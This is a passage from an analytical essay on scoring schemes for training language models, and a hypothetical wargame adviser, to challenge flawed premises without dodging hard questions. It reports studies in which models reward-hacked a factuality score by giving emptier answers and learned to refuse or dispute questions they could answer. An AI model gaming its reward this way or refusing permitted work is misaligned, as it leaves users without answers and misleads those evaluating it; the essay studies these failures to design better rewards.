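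The table shows the results on three test sets, before and after training. In Facts Grounding the model has a document to work from, while in FactScore and LongFact it answers from memory. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Test set and model | Claims per response | Correct claims (%) | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding, MiMo-7B | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2 → 94.0 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
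| Facts Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6 → 93.1 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7 → 91.2 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9 → 97.3 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FactScore, MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1 → 27.2 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| FactScore, Qwen3-4B | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7 → 75.7 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

The responses became more accurate everywhere, but on Facts Grounding and LongFact most of the models' claims had already been correct, and so was much of what they dropped. MiMo's Facts Grounding responses contained fewer than half as many correct claims as before. Shorter responses were an improvement on FactScore, where most of the original claims were false. Qwen3-4B halved the length of its responses there and still gave more correct claims.

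Wang and colleagues call the overly brief responses reward hacking, meaning that training raised the score without producing what the designers wanted. They tried two more countermeasures. One gave a reward only when a judge found the new response more informative than the original model's, but it barely increased the number of claims. They suspect the judge kept preferring the shorter responses because the original ones contained so many errors. The other countermeasure scored the number of claims relative to the original response. It made responses longer late in training, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the three methods on all three test sets.

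A strategic adviser could easily learn the same habit. "Prepare the convoy, monitor the ports and keep options open" contains almost nothing that a judge could mark as wrong. Organisers who stop rewarding challenges would therefore still see avoidance if the judge continues to punish errors much more heavily than empty advice.

The models also learned caution faster than they learned facts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose only slightly until later. For short answers like these, Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for a refusal, which is a fixed credit with c = 0.1. SimpleQA has much harder questions, and Qwen3-4B got only 2.7 per cent of them right before training. Under the escape condition, it should stop answering most of them, and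 it did. Its wrong answers fell from 70.6 to 13.0 per cent, and its correct ones fell to 1.8 per cent. It's hard to object to these refusals, since the model didn't know the answers.

### Larger credits and habits that spread

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, all of which had solutions, and varied the penalty for errors. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, equivalent to credits from 0.5 to 0.83, its wrong answers fell below 2 per cent, and it abstained on 5 to 10 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, equivalent to a credit of 0.95, it abstained on everything.

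The middle of that range looks like good judgment in a puzzle solver. But an adviser that had written "the premises are unrealistic" wherever this model wrote "I don't know" would have disputed most of the hard exercises and few of the easy ones, even though every premise was sound. An organiser who looked only at the hard exercises might even think the adviser was good at spotting bad scenarios.

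The timing of the evaluation can matter too. With a penalty of 10, the same model abstained on 97 per cent of easy puzzles around step 80, but by step 300 it was answering about 90 per cent of them again. The researchers interpret this as the model learning when to answer, not losing the ability to solve the puzzles.

In real training, models don't follow the escape condition question by question. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model that initially answered 70 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems correctly. With a credit equivalent to 0.90, it learned to abstain on at least 99 per cent of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering those would almost certainly have earned more reward. With a credit equivalent to about 0.75, only slightly above its initial accuracy, the model answered 94 per cent of problems, because its accuracy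 rose past the threshold within 40 training steps. So a credit slightly above p doesn't necessarily lead to escape if the adviser improves quickly enough.

Che and colleagues show more directly that training on hard questions can make a model stop answering easy ones. They trained a model on a mix of questions it could answer and questions it usually got wrong, and penalised errors. On 500 of the easier questions, the median probability that the model would answer fell from about 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. The probability did not fall when they removed the reward signal from the harder questions. A larger model also stopped answering and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

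Che and colleagues chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points on average, so we can't tell from their result how common such a collapse would be in ordinary training. But organisers could miss one, because a model that stops answering also stops losing points. Its average reward then rises towards zero, which looks like progress on the training curve. In an exercise programme, a batch of very difficult scenarios could likewise teach the adviser to dispute scenarios it could have handled well.

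Bottman and Oblomkov's bug-finding experiment is closer to a premise challenge, because calling a program buggy means finding fault with the material supplied. An answer of "buggy" scored nothing without proof, so it never scored on a correct program, while "correct" always scored 0.3. When a proven bug scored a little over 0.8, two models ended up calling correct programs correct about as often as before. When it scored about 1.25, the share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80 to 45 per cent for one model and from 74 to 52 per cent for the other. Rewarding warranted challenges too highly can therefore produce false alarms, even if false alarms never score anything.

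Including exercises with sound premises in the training set also matters. In one run, the researchers trained a model only on buggy programs, and after 30 steps it called every correct program buggy. A single run is weak evidence, but the result isn't surprising. Organisers who train an adviser only on exercises with flawed premises should expect it to find flaws in sound premises too.

Some researchers have tried to prevent over-abstention by varying the credit for abstaining from question to question. *TIAR* gives the highest credit when every attempt at a question fails and turns it into a penalty when every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also bases the credit on the model's estimated chance of success and lowers it when the model refuses too often. Both methods are reasonable for teaching a model to admit ignorance, but if applied to premise challenges, they would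 give the most credit on the hardest exercises, whether or not the premises were flawed. Lowering the credit when challenges become too frequent is more promising, but organisers would need to know roughly how many of their exercises contain a flaw.

These experiments all use small models, and most measure abstention, which may not behave exactly like a premise challenge. A learned habit of refusing can also depend heavily on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which explicitly invited it to say "I don't know." When they removed the invitation from the test prompts, the model stopped refusing unanswerable questions altogether. An instruction not to fight the scenario might similarly suppress escapes, but it would probably suppress warranted challenges too.

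### The case for tolerating false alarms

False alarms waste time, but a missed flaw can cost far more. Suppose a false alarm costs a, a missed flaw costs m, and a premise is flawed with probability f. Staying silent costs fm on average and challenging costs (1 − f)a, so a challenge is worth making when

f > a/(a + m).

If a missed flaw is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the adviser should challenge a premise whenever it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of a flaw. Nine out of ten challenges made at that threshold would be false alarms, but challenging would still do no more harm on average than staying silent. This seems to fit the port premise, where a false alarm might take the staff an hour checking the ally's constitution, while a missed flaw could leave real ships short of fuel outside a closed harbour.

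Models without special training seem far more likely to accept a flawed premise than to reject a sound one. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, one with a flawed premise and one without. The models identified the flaw in about 49 per cent of the flawed requests and wrongly criticised only 0.55 per cent of the sound ones. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), models that discuss images "corrected" sound premises only about 1 per cent of the time. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a model running on a personal device that refused 0.7 per cent of answerable questions but invented answers to 69.1 per cent of questions with false premises, although comparable models did much better. An adviser that started from rates like these could become considerably more suspicious before false alarms became the bigger problem. The low false-alarm rates may not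 carry over to exercises, though, because it is much easier to call a wargame unrealistic than an ordinary request.

*Abstain-R1* gives some idea of how many false alarms come with each extra flaw caught. The researchers rewarded "I don't know" only on unanswerable questions and varied the penalty for saying it on answerable ones. Without a penalty, the model said it on 82.4 per cent of unanswerable questions and 36.2 per cent of answerable ones. With the full penalty, the rates were 68.1 and 20.4 per cent. If 30 in every 100 exercises were flawed and an adviser had the same rates, it would catch about four more flaws without the penalty but raise about 11 more false alarms. That would be worthwhile if a missed flaw did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 10 in 100 were flawed, a missed flaw would have to do about 10 times as much harm.

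In *Abstain-R1*, each false alarm also left the user without an answer, and accuracy on answerable questions was 11 points lower without the penalty. Asking again may recover some of those answers. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeatedly gave a model the logic puzzles it had abstained on, its overall accuracy rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent. Organisers who suspect that an adviser is rejecting the premises to avoid the question can also ask it to answer anyway, if someone has time to read the response and ask again.

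These arguments justify being generous to challenges that give some indication of where the flaw is. They offer much weaker support for a fixed credit, because a fixed credit encourages the adviser to object when p is low, whereas the calculation above depends on f. An adviser that writes "this is unrealistic" in every exercise will have challenged every flawed one, but the staff won't know what to check.

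Still, organisers should be careful about dismissing a complaint just because it is vague. The Blue air commanders in Rubel's game could say only that their results looked wrong, but their complaints led the staff to the outdated figure.

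## Can one graded score reward both good answers and good challenges?

A fixed credit for challenges fails because the adviser gets it whether or not the premise is flawed. Organisers can instead give a large reward for a warranted challenge and none for a false alarm. To do this, they need training exercises in which they know which premises are flawed, and the simplest way to get those is to plant the flaws themselves. They don't tell the adviser where the flaws are, so it has to weigh its doubts about a premise against the reward it can expect for an answer.

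### Four cases and a threshold

Suppose the adviser must either answer within the premises or challenge one of them. The premise is either sound or flawed, which makes four cases, and a simple scheme might reward them like this:

| | Premise is sound | Premise is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser answers within the premises | p | 0 |
| Adviser challenges the premise | 0 | 1 |

As before, p is the chance that the judge approves the adviser's answer, so it is also the average reward for answering a sound exercise. Let L1 be the reward that the adviser loses by challenging a sound premise, and L2 the reward that it loses by accepting a flawed one. Here L1 is p and L2 is 1. These losses work like the costs of false alarms and missed flaws in the last section, so if the premise is flawed with probability f, the adviser gains by challenging when

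f > L1/(L1 + L2).

L1 and L2 are losses to the adviser, whereas the losses discussed earlier fell on the organisers. The organisers choose L1 and L2, so they can set them in proportion to the harm that false alarms and missed flaws do.

The formula is standard. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derives it for any choice between two options when the truth has two possible states. *The threshold model revisited* describes a medical version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Ling and Sheng's *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008) gives the example of searching airline passengers for bombs, which is worthwhile even though almost all searches are false alarms.

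Elkan's analysis also shows why a fixed credit goes wrong. One option dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the truth is, so there is never a reason to choose the other. Under a fixed credit, one of the two options always dominates. The four-case scheme improves on this because neither option dominates, and an adviser that is certain the premises are sound can't gain by disputing them, however hard the question is.

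### Hard questions still attract challenges

In this scheme, an adviser gains by challenging if it puts the chance of a flaw above p/(1 + p), where p is its chance of a good answer. The threshold therefore still depends on the difficulty of the exercise. It is about 47 per cent when the adviser has a 90 per cent chance of a good answer, and about 17 per cent when that chance is 20 per cent.

Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the ally will keep its ports shut. In the easy convoy exercise, where p was 0.8, the threshold for challenging the premise is 44 per cent, so the adviser recommends sending the ships without mentioning its doubt. In the exercise with hostile submarines, p was 0.3 and the threshold is 23 per cent, so the adviser challenges the premise, even though the ally is no more likely to keep its ports shut.

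This is partly defensible, because an adviser that gives up a poor answer to raise a doubt loses little, so perhaps it should speak up more readily when it has little else to offer. But the staff will spend the same hour checking the ally's constitution whether or not the scenario includes submarines, and the sponsor gets no recommendation on the question where help was most needed. Elkan allows for stakes that vary from case to case, as when a bank decides whether to approve card payments of different sizes. There the threshold should move, because the bank loses more on a large fraudulent payment. In the exercises the threshold moves even though the check takes the staff the same amount of time.

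Organisers can try other scoring schemes. The table shows how likely a flaw must be under four schemes before challenging the exercise scores higher on average than answering it. In all four, answering a sound exercise scores p on average.

| Warranted challenge | False alarm | Answer to a flawed exercise | Threshold at p = 0.9 | Threshold at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 47% | 17% |
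| 1 | 0 | p | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 66% | 55% |
| 9 | −1 | 0 | 17% | 12% |

Awarding p for good answers to flawed exercises makes the difficulty effect much worse, because the threshold then equals p. This is a problem because sponsors often have good reason to reward such answers.

A penalty of 1 for false alarms makes difficulty matter far less. However, the adviser will then challenge a premise only if it judges the premise more likely flawed than sound, so it would never mention a 30 per cent doubt about the ports. Raising the reward for a warranted challenge to 9 brings that threshold back down, but a good convoy plan then earns very little compared with a successful objection, so training gives the adviser much less incentive to improve its plans. A lenient judge also does more damage, because every false alarm it mistakes for a warranted challenge earns nine times as much as a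 good plan.

The organisers could instead adjust the score for a false alarm from one exercise to the next. If they score it at p − k, the adviser always loses k by challenging a sound premise, and with k at one ninth the threshold is 10 per cent in every exercise. They would need to estimate p. *To Answer or to Abstain* does this by running an earlier version of the model on every training question and counting how often it is right. Doing the same for convoy plans would mean having a judge score many plans per exercise. The estimate would also have to be very accurate, because if it were too high by more than one ninth, the adviser would again score more by challenging than by answering, even when it had no doubt about the premise.

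### What training makes of the payoffs

Organisers can use a threshold to work out which behaviour scores best, but training may not produce that behaviour. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained two reasoning models using the table's third scheme, with abstaining in place of challenging. One of them, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, had abstained on 19 per cent of questions with missing information. After training it abstained on 53 per cent of them and still answered 99 per cent of the sound questions.

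They then trained a version that had to judge whether the question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. This version abstained on 88.5 per cent of the flawed questions but answered only 92 per cent of the sound ones, and its share of correct answers to sound questions fell to 87 per cent, from 92 per cent before any training. The main rewards had not changed. The model also earned bonuses for using the right format and acting on its verdict, but it could earn those with either verdict. So the warm-up examples and the order of the steps, perhaps helped by a small reward for length, made a large difference that the threshold doesn't predict. A prompt telling the untrained model to check for missing information also reached 53 per cent, so training with the plain reward did no better than a prompt.

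These results apply to strategy better than most, because the training questions were mainly mathematical and the test included history and medical diagnosis. But the results are averages over all the test sets, and every flawed question lacked information rather than containing a convenient falsehood like the open ports.

The effect of the reward also depends on a model's earlier training. *To Answer or to Abstain* compares models trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a simple right-or-wrong reward and some unanswerable questions mixed in. When 30 per cent of the training questions were unanswerable, a model trained from scratch ended up refusing 52 per cent of the test questions, while one that had first studied 5,000 worked examples of searching refused 1.8 per cent. The inexperienced model probably got few answers right early on, so refusing earned it more reward than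 answering. The experienced one may have refused too rarely for the reward to reinforce refusing. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

The penalties for false alarms in *Abstain-R1* offer a more direct check on L1. If L1 is right, a higher penalty should make the model say "I don't know" less often everywhere, and going from no penalty to half the full one had that effect. Going from half to the full penalty reduced false alarms by another 2.4 points, but correct refusals rose by 4.2 points. The model improved on both measures, which counts slightly against L1, though a difference this small could easily be noise.

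### Grading five kinds of response

So far the adviser has had only two options, but *Ask, Condition or Abstain* grades five kinds of response to a flawed problem. It is the most thorough attempt to teach a model to do something more useful than refuse.

The researchers started from DeepScaleR, the same collection of competition problems as in the Hallucination Tax experiments. A language model split each problem into background, conditions and question, then drew the solution as a graph showing which conditions each step depended on. It then damaged a condition that the answer needed, by deleting a number, making a relationship vague, dropping or replacing a qualifier, swapping in an unrelated quantity, or narrowing a definition until it no longer covered the question. The model rewrote the damaged problem to read naturally, and an automatic filter discarded failures. When experts checked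 556 candidates, the filter agreed with them 93 per cent of the time. The process produced 120,000 training problems, each with a note of what was missing.

In one problem, a contest has ten questions, with 5 points gained for each correct answer and 2 lost for each wrong one. Olivia answers every question and scores 29, so she got seven right. The damaged version replaces the point values with a statement that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them. For each kind of response, the table gives the reward, an invented example, and the score on the researchers' test, the Missing-Premise Benchmark.

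| Behaviour | Example | Reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | "Seven." | −1.0 | 0 |
| Explicit assumption | "Assuming 5 points for a correct answer and 2 off for a wrong one, seven." | −0.3 | 25 |
| Abstention | "There isn't enough information to say." | 0.3 | 50 |
| Conditional answer | "If a correct answer gains a and a wrong one loses b, (29 + 10b)/(a + b)." | 0.6 | 75 |
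| Question | "How many points is each answer worth?" | 1.0 | 100 |

The researchers mixed these with ordinary problems, at the 30 per cent share mentioned earlier, and compared the result with four baselines. The "Warm-up only" model was trained to imitate worked examples, without reinforcement learning. "Answer-only" added reinforcement learning on sound problems alone. "I don't know" used the Hallucination Tax recipe, which rewards refusal on flawed problems. In "Prompting", the model was simply told to express its uncertainty. The first three columns of figures show average behaviour scores on flawed problems, and the last three show the percentage of ordinary problems solved, from grade-school questions (GSM8K) to a hard competition (AIME).

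| Model and training | Missing-Premise Benchmark | UMWP | SUM | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, warm-up only | 22.8 | 33.5 | 20.5 | 83.7 | 75.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompting | 9.6 | 32.0 | 14.0 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, answer-only | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, "I don't know" | 48.7 | 45.7 | 43.0 | 88.0 | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, five behaviours | 51.7 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 64.2 |
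| Qwen3-14B, warm-up only | 29.2 | 43.9 | 28.1 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, answer-only | 5.3 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, "I don't know" | 49.4 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, five behaviours | 57.2 | 56.9 | 46.6 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 69.6 |

Answer-only training again did badly on flawed problems, scoring well below the warm-up that preceded it. Grading five behaviours fixed this, with modest losses on other tests. Compared with answer-only training, the smaller model lost 2.4 points on GSM8K and less than a point on the two harder sets. The larger one lost 4.2 points on GSM8K and gained slightly on AIME. On broader tests, the smaller model matched its answer-only score on LiveBench but scored 53.7 rather than 56.0 on SciBench, a set of college science problems.

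The advantage over plain refusal is less impressive. A model that replied "I don't know" to every flawed problem would score 50, so a model that mostly abstains could score 51.7. The comparison also favours the new method, because its training reward and the benchmark use the same five categories in the same order. The "I don't know" model was not rewarded for asking questions in training, but lost marks on the benchmark for not asking them. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the margins are gains under their own rubric. Human experts agreed with the AI judge on 95 to 98 per cent of sampled labels, which supports the labels but not the decision to give a question twice the marks of an abstention.

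The course of training suggests that the model learned to do more than refuse. Abstention appeared quickly, while conditional answers and questions came more slowly and gradually replaced some of the abstentions. This order fits the scoring. Abstaining instead of silently inventing missing information gains 1.3, and the model can use the same sentence for every flawed problem. Asking a question gains only 0.7 more and requires the model to work out what is missing. An adviser trained on a graded score might therefore make vague objections for a long time before it learned to make specific ones, and organisers who stopped training early would get an adviser that still made vague ones.

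The share of flawed problems mattered as well. In shorter runs of 100 steps on 10,000 problems, the smaller model's results were:

| Share of flawed problems | Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

The share of flawed exercises acts like a payoff because, in Ling and Sheng's theory, doubling the frequency of one kind of case has the same effect as doubling the penalty for missing it. Raising the share from 10 to 50 per cent changes the odds of a flaw from 1:9 to 1:1, which is equivalent to multiplying L2 by nine. Organisers who set their payoffs carefully and then put flaws in half the training exercises have in effect changed those payoffs. They also can't simply match the share to reality, because they don't know how often real exercises are flawed.

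The kind of flaw used in training also matters. When the researchers replaced their training problems with ones made by a simpler method, which cuts a single link in the solution, the benchmark score dropped from 51.7 to 15.4. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a similar finding for images, from an experiment that trained a model on 12,000 examples, half of them questions with a false premise about a valid picture. On valid questions about invalid pictures, the trained model's rate of unsupported answers was 0.74, compared with 0.45 for the untrained model. That experiment used a single run and imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Still, organisers shouldn't assume that an adviser rewarded for catching wrong fleet sizes will also notice an implausible ally or a missing diplomatic option.

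### Why this ranking does not fit an exercise

In the contest problem, nobody gave the model permission to assume that a correct answer earns 5 points, so it is fair to penalize the model slightly for doing so. But in an exercise, the sponsor supplies the assumption and asks for an answer built on it. "Assuming the ports open within two days, send the convoy" is a good response to the convoy exercise, yet the ranking would give it −0.3 because it states an assumption. "Send the convoy", which leaves the same assumption unstated, could earn −1.0.

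"I can't recommend anything without knowing whether the ports will open" scores 0.3, and "Will the ports open?" scores the full 1.0, even though the scenario already states that they will. An adviser trained on this ranking would learn to treat facts specified in the scenario as missing information and keep asking about them.

Questions can help. For example, "Does the ally's parliament have to approve this?" might lead the controllers straight to the flaw. But the training in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* ends once the model asks a question, so the model never practises using a reply. Controllers with one afternoon also can't answer a question from every adviser at every move.

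The ranking does suit details the scenario leaves open. If the exercise doesn't say how much fuel the ally's ports hold, an adviser deserves credit for asking or for planning for several possibilities, and a penalty for inventing a figure. So organisers could use the five grades for gaps and a different score for stipulated premises, provided the judge can distinguish gaps from premises.

### Judging the premise before answering

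*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) scores premises by whether they are true, which is closer to what an exercise needs. Its model answers questions about photographs. An automated process picks out something in the photograph, writes a short caption that includes it, and builds questions that assume either the correct detail or a false one while asking about something else. If the photograph shows a red bus, a question might ask what the driver of the blue bus is wearing. The false details fall into 13 types, including colours, numbers, spatial relations and common sense.

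After a stage of imitation, the model trained with three rewards: one for the required format, one for the right answer, and one for the quality of its written reasoning. An AI judge set the third by checking whether the reasoning was coherent, relevant and supported the conclusion. This reward was included because a model can reach the right verdict by luck, or write reasoning that contradicts it. The paper doesn't give the rewards' relative weights.

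This design suits exercises because it counts accepting a sound premise as correct. Training includes both sound and false premises, so a model that disputes everything will often be wrong. Rewarding reasoning would also give the model less incentive to say "this is unrealistic", since that remark does little to support a conclusion about the ports.

The gains were small, however. The share of the model's challenges that were warranted rose from 84.0 to 86.2 per cent after training. Among the questions whose premises it accepted, the share with sound premises rose from 70.9 to 74.9 per cent, so about a quarter still had false premises. The published results also don't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the imitation stage.

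Organisers can't check in advance whether an ally will open its ports, the way they can check the colour of the bus against a photograph. The judge of the reasoning has a similar problem, because a coherent argument that the ally's parliament can't meet for a week supports the challenge very well even if the adviser made up the parliamentary calendar. Organisers could probably use this design for facts about the world, where records exist, but for assumptions about actors it would largely reward persuasive writing.

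### Conditional answers as a middle course

An adviser can give a conditional answer, such as "If the ports open within two days, send the convoy; if not, hold it until a tanker is available." This gives the sponsor an answer that accepts the premise and shows the staff what that answer depends on. The adviser doesn't have to claim the premise is false, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether it is. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain* this kind of response earns 0.6, less than a question, but in an exercise it may often be the best response.

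Giving credit for conditional answers also reduces the effect of difficulty. Suppose a conditional answer scores 0.9p when the premise is sound, a tenth less than a plain answer, and 0.5 when it is flawed, with the other scores unchanged from the simple four-case scheme. In the easy convoy exercise, where p is 0.8, a plain answer scores best when the chance of a flaw is below 14 per cent, a conditional answer between 14 and 59 per cent, and a bare challenge above that. In the submarine exercise, where p is 0.3, a conditional answer scores best between 6 and 35 per cent. An adviser with a 30 per cent doubt about the ports would now give a conditional answer in both exercises, which is sensible. The thresholds still depend on p, so an adviser with a 40 per cent doubt would give a conditional answer in the easy exercise and a bare challenge in the hard one.

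Without the deduction of a tenth, a conditional answer would earn as much as a plain one when the premise is sound and more when it is flawed. The adviser would then make every answer conditional, even on the existence of the hostile navy. But any deduction also discourages the adviser from mentioning a dependence that the staff would like to know about, and it's hard to say how large the deduction should be.

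A strategic adviser also can't give the neat conditional answers that are possible in mathematics. One formula covers every possible scoring rule in Olivia's contest, but an adviser has to write out each case. Ten premises that could each fail give 1,024 combinations, so it has to choose a few to mention. Some premises can't be handled well with a conditional at all. "If only sending or not sending is allowed, don't send" is a clumsy way to point out that the exercise should have offered negotiation.

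The more serious limitation is that a condition shows what a plan depends on but not how much the adviser doubts it. An adviser that puts the chance of closed ports at 5 per cent and one that puts it at 95 per cent can both write "if the ports open", and the staff can't tell which of them to worry about. Elkan advises that ordinary classifiers estimate probabilities first and that the seriousness of each kind of error be taken into account afterwards. An adviser could similarly state its doubt as a number beside its answer, so that the staff could decide whether to spend an hour on the ally's constitution. But if one score covers the whole response, the judge still has to decide how much a well-founded doubt counts relative to a good convoy plan, and the adviser will learn to trade one for the other at that rate.

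## How can challenges be logged and scored apart from the answer?

Organisers can ask for both a plan and doubts about the premises in every response, and score the two separately, so that advisers don't have to choose between them. The adviser writes a complete answer that accepts the exercise's premises, then adds a challenge log below it listing the premises it thinks are wrong and why.

### What the adviser writes

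Under the instructions, the adviser must recommend a course of action as if every stated premise were true, then list its challenges under a fixed heading, or write "none" there. Software splits the response at the heading into the answer and the log of challenges. One judge gets the exercise and the answer, with the usual instruction to assume that the scenario is plausible, and never sees the log. Another judge scores the log, but also has to read the answer to tell whether a challenged premise is material to the recommendation.

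In the convoy exercise, the answer might begin: "Send the convoy tomorrow night. The merchant ships refuel in the ally's main port on the third day and wait there while the escorts rotate." It mentions no doubts. The log might then contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | "The neighbouring ally will open its ports within two days." |
| Reason for doubt | The ally's parliament has to approve the opening, and it is in recess for another week. |
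| Evidence | The country brief supplied with the exercise gives both the approval rule and the dates of the recess. The government could recall parliament early, but the brief mentions no plan to do so. |
| Probability that the premise is false | 60 per cent |
| What would change | Hold the convoy until a tanker can sail with it. |
| How to check | Ask the ally's embassy whether the government can open the ports without a vote. |

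An objection such as "This is unrealistic" doesn't fit the form, because it doesn't quote a premise or give the staff anything to check. The probability shows whether a doubt is mild or strong, which a condition such as "if the ports open" can't do. The entry also shows the sponsor what follows if the condition fails, without making the plan longer or vaguer.

The form works less well for premises that limit the options, such as "The choice is to send or not to send," because the adviser can't assign them a probability of being false. The adviser could instead name the missing option, here safe passage for food and medicine, and estimate how likely the sponsor is to want it considered.

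The judge of the answer must not see the log. A judge who reads there that the ports will probably stay shut may well mark down a plan that needs them open, even though the instructions required that plan. The adviser would then learn to leave its log empty. A judge who instead admired the adviser's candour would let a good log make up for a poor plan.

This format also stops advisers from using objections to avoid a hard exercise. An adviser that writes only a log earns no points for the missing answer, and an adviser that objects can still try for a good answer. A hard exercise therefore doesn't make objecting more attractive. Organisers still have to decide how many points a log entry earns, and a careless choice could bring the false alarms back.

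### Sending each reward to its own part

The two judges produce two scores, which the training algorithm must use to update one model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes a simple way to reward a response in segments by scoring each segment and adding up the scores. For the adviser, using the total as the reward would bring back the trade-off, because GRPO makes all the words in a response more likely or less likely together, so the words of the answer would get credit for the log.

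Suppose a group contains two convoy plans. The simple plan depends on one doubtful premise, the open ports. The sprawling plan also sends half the ships by a longer route, for no good reason, so it depends on two more doubtful premises: a week of calm weather and an assurance that the hostile navy will let neutral-flagged ships pass. The judge marks the sprawling plan down as needlessly complicated, but its log has three good entries instead of one. If each entry earns 0.3, the scores might be:

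| | Answer | Log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Sprawling plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The sprawling response's total score is 0.2 above average, so training makes all of it more likely, including the pointless detour. The adviser would gradually learn to write plans with more to object to. In general, once organisers add the two scores, the adviser can raise its total by weakening the answer whenever the log gains more than the answer loses. If organisers shrink the log's share of the total, the log has to gain more to offset a weaker answer, but the incentive remains, and a very small share gives the adviser little reason to write a good log.

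Adding the answer and log scores together can also hide useful information. If a response's answer scores 0.4 above average and its log scores 0.4 below, its total is average, so training neither reinforces the good answer nor discourages the bad log.

The remedy is to keep the comparisons apart. Let A be the answer's score minus the group's average answer score, and let L be the same difference for the log. With one total, every word gets a push of A + L. With separate rewards, the push is

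A for each word of the answer, and L for each word of the log.

The sprawling plan then gets −0.1 and its log gets +0.3, so the adviser learns to write fewer such plans while still learning from the log.

*MCPDisCo* (2026), a method for training AI agents that use outside tools, makes a similar division between a model's written reasoning and its actions. Each part has its own mask, a string of ones and zeros that switches a reward on or off for each word, and no word falls under both masks. Masks are routine in this kind of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, tells developers to mask out search results and tool outputs so that training doesn't reinforce text the model didn't generate, and warns that a masking bug can silently ruin a training run. In an exercise, if the software split the response a line too early, the last sentence of the plan would earn the reward meant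 for the log.

A reinforcement learning algorithm would normally credit the plan for the log's reward, because the plan affects the log. But that credit encourages sprawling plans, so organisers have to deliberately mask the plan from the log's reward.

The simple plan's log scores −0.3 in these comparisons, even though its one entry may be excellent, because the plan gave the adviser less to object to. Over many samples this effect should largely cancel out, since it lowers the scores of good and bad logs for that plan alike, but it makes training noisier. Organisers could instead have the adviser write several logs for each answer and compare those with one another.

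### What still leaks between the parts

*MCPDisCo* claims only that its masks remove direct credit from one part to the other. Indirect effects remain, most obviously through the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before its answer. It may contain both a fuel calculation for the plan and a note about the parliamentary recess for the log.

Organisers have to decide which reward the working gets. If it gets only the answer's reward, training may remove the note about parliament as a distraction, much as answer-only training would. If it gets both, the working is again trained on the total, and the adviser can learn to plan a fragile answer there so that it has more to report in the log. A cleaner arrangement has two passages of working, one before the answer and one before the log, each with the reward of the part that follows it. The adviser can still read its earlier notes when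 it writes the log, but the log's reward does not apply to them.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) offers a finer way to divide credit. In its example, a database query is wrong only in its choice of column, yet ordinary training credits the whole query. The proposed method replays the response with and without information about what a given reward checks, then gives most of that reward's credit to the words whose probabilities change most. This might separate the fuel calculation from the note about parliament. Using it on the answer would be risky, though, because a sentence that relies on the doubtful ports could easily count as relevant to the log's reward and be reinforced when it should not be.

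The log and the plan also share the model's numerical settings. An update that makes "the ports may stay shut" more likely in the log may also make it more likely in the plan, or make the plan more timid. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic-puzzle model, an update on one puzzle moved the verdicts on all the others. The leak may be much smaller here because the fixed heading gives the adviser a clear signal of which part it is writing, but masks can't guarantee that.

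A separate model could write the log, which would stop the leak through shared settings. But the second model couldn't record what the first had detected and left out unless it also received the first model's working. The first model would also go back to being trained only on its answers, and would probably report fewer flaws when used alone.

None of these papers trained a strategic adviser. The masking calculation is the same for any text that software can split into two parts, but the amount of leakage between them could be quite different when the parts are a convoy plan and a list of doubts about it.

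### Answer first or log first

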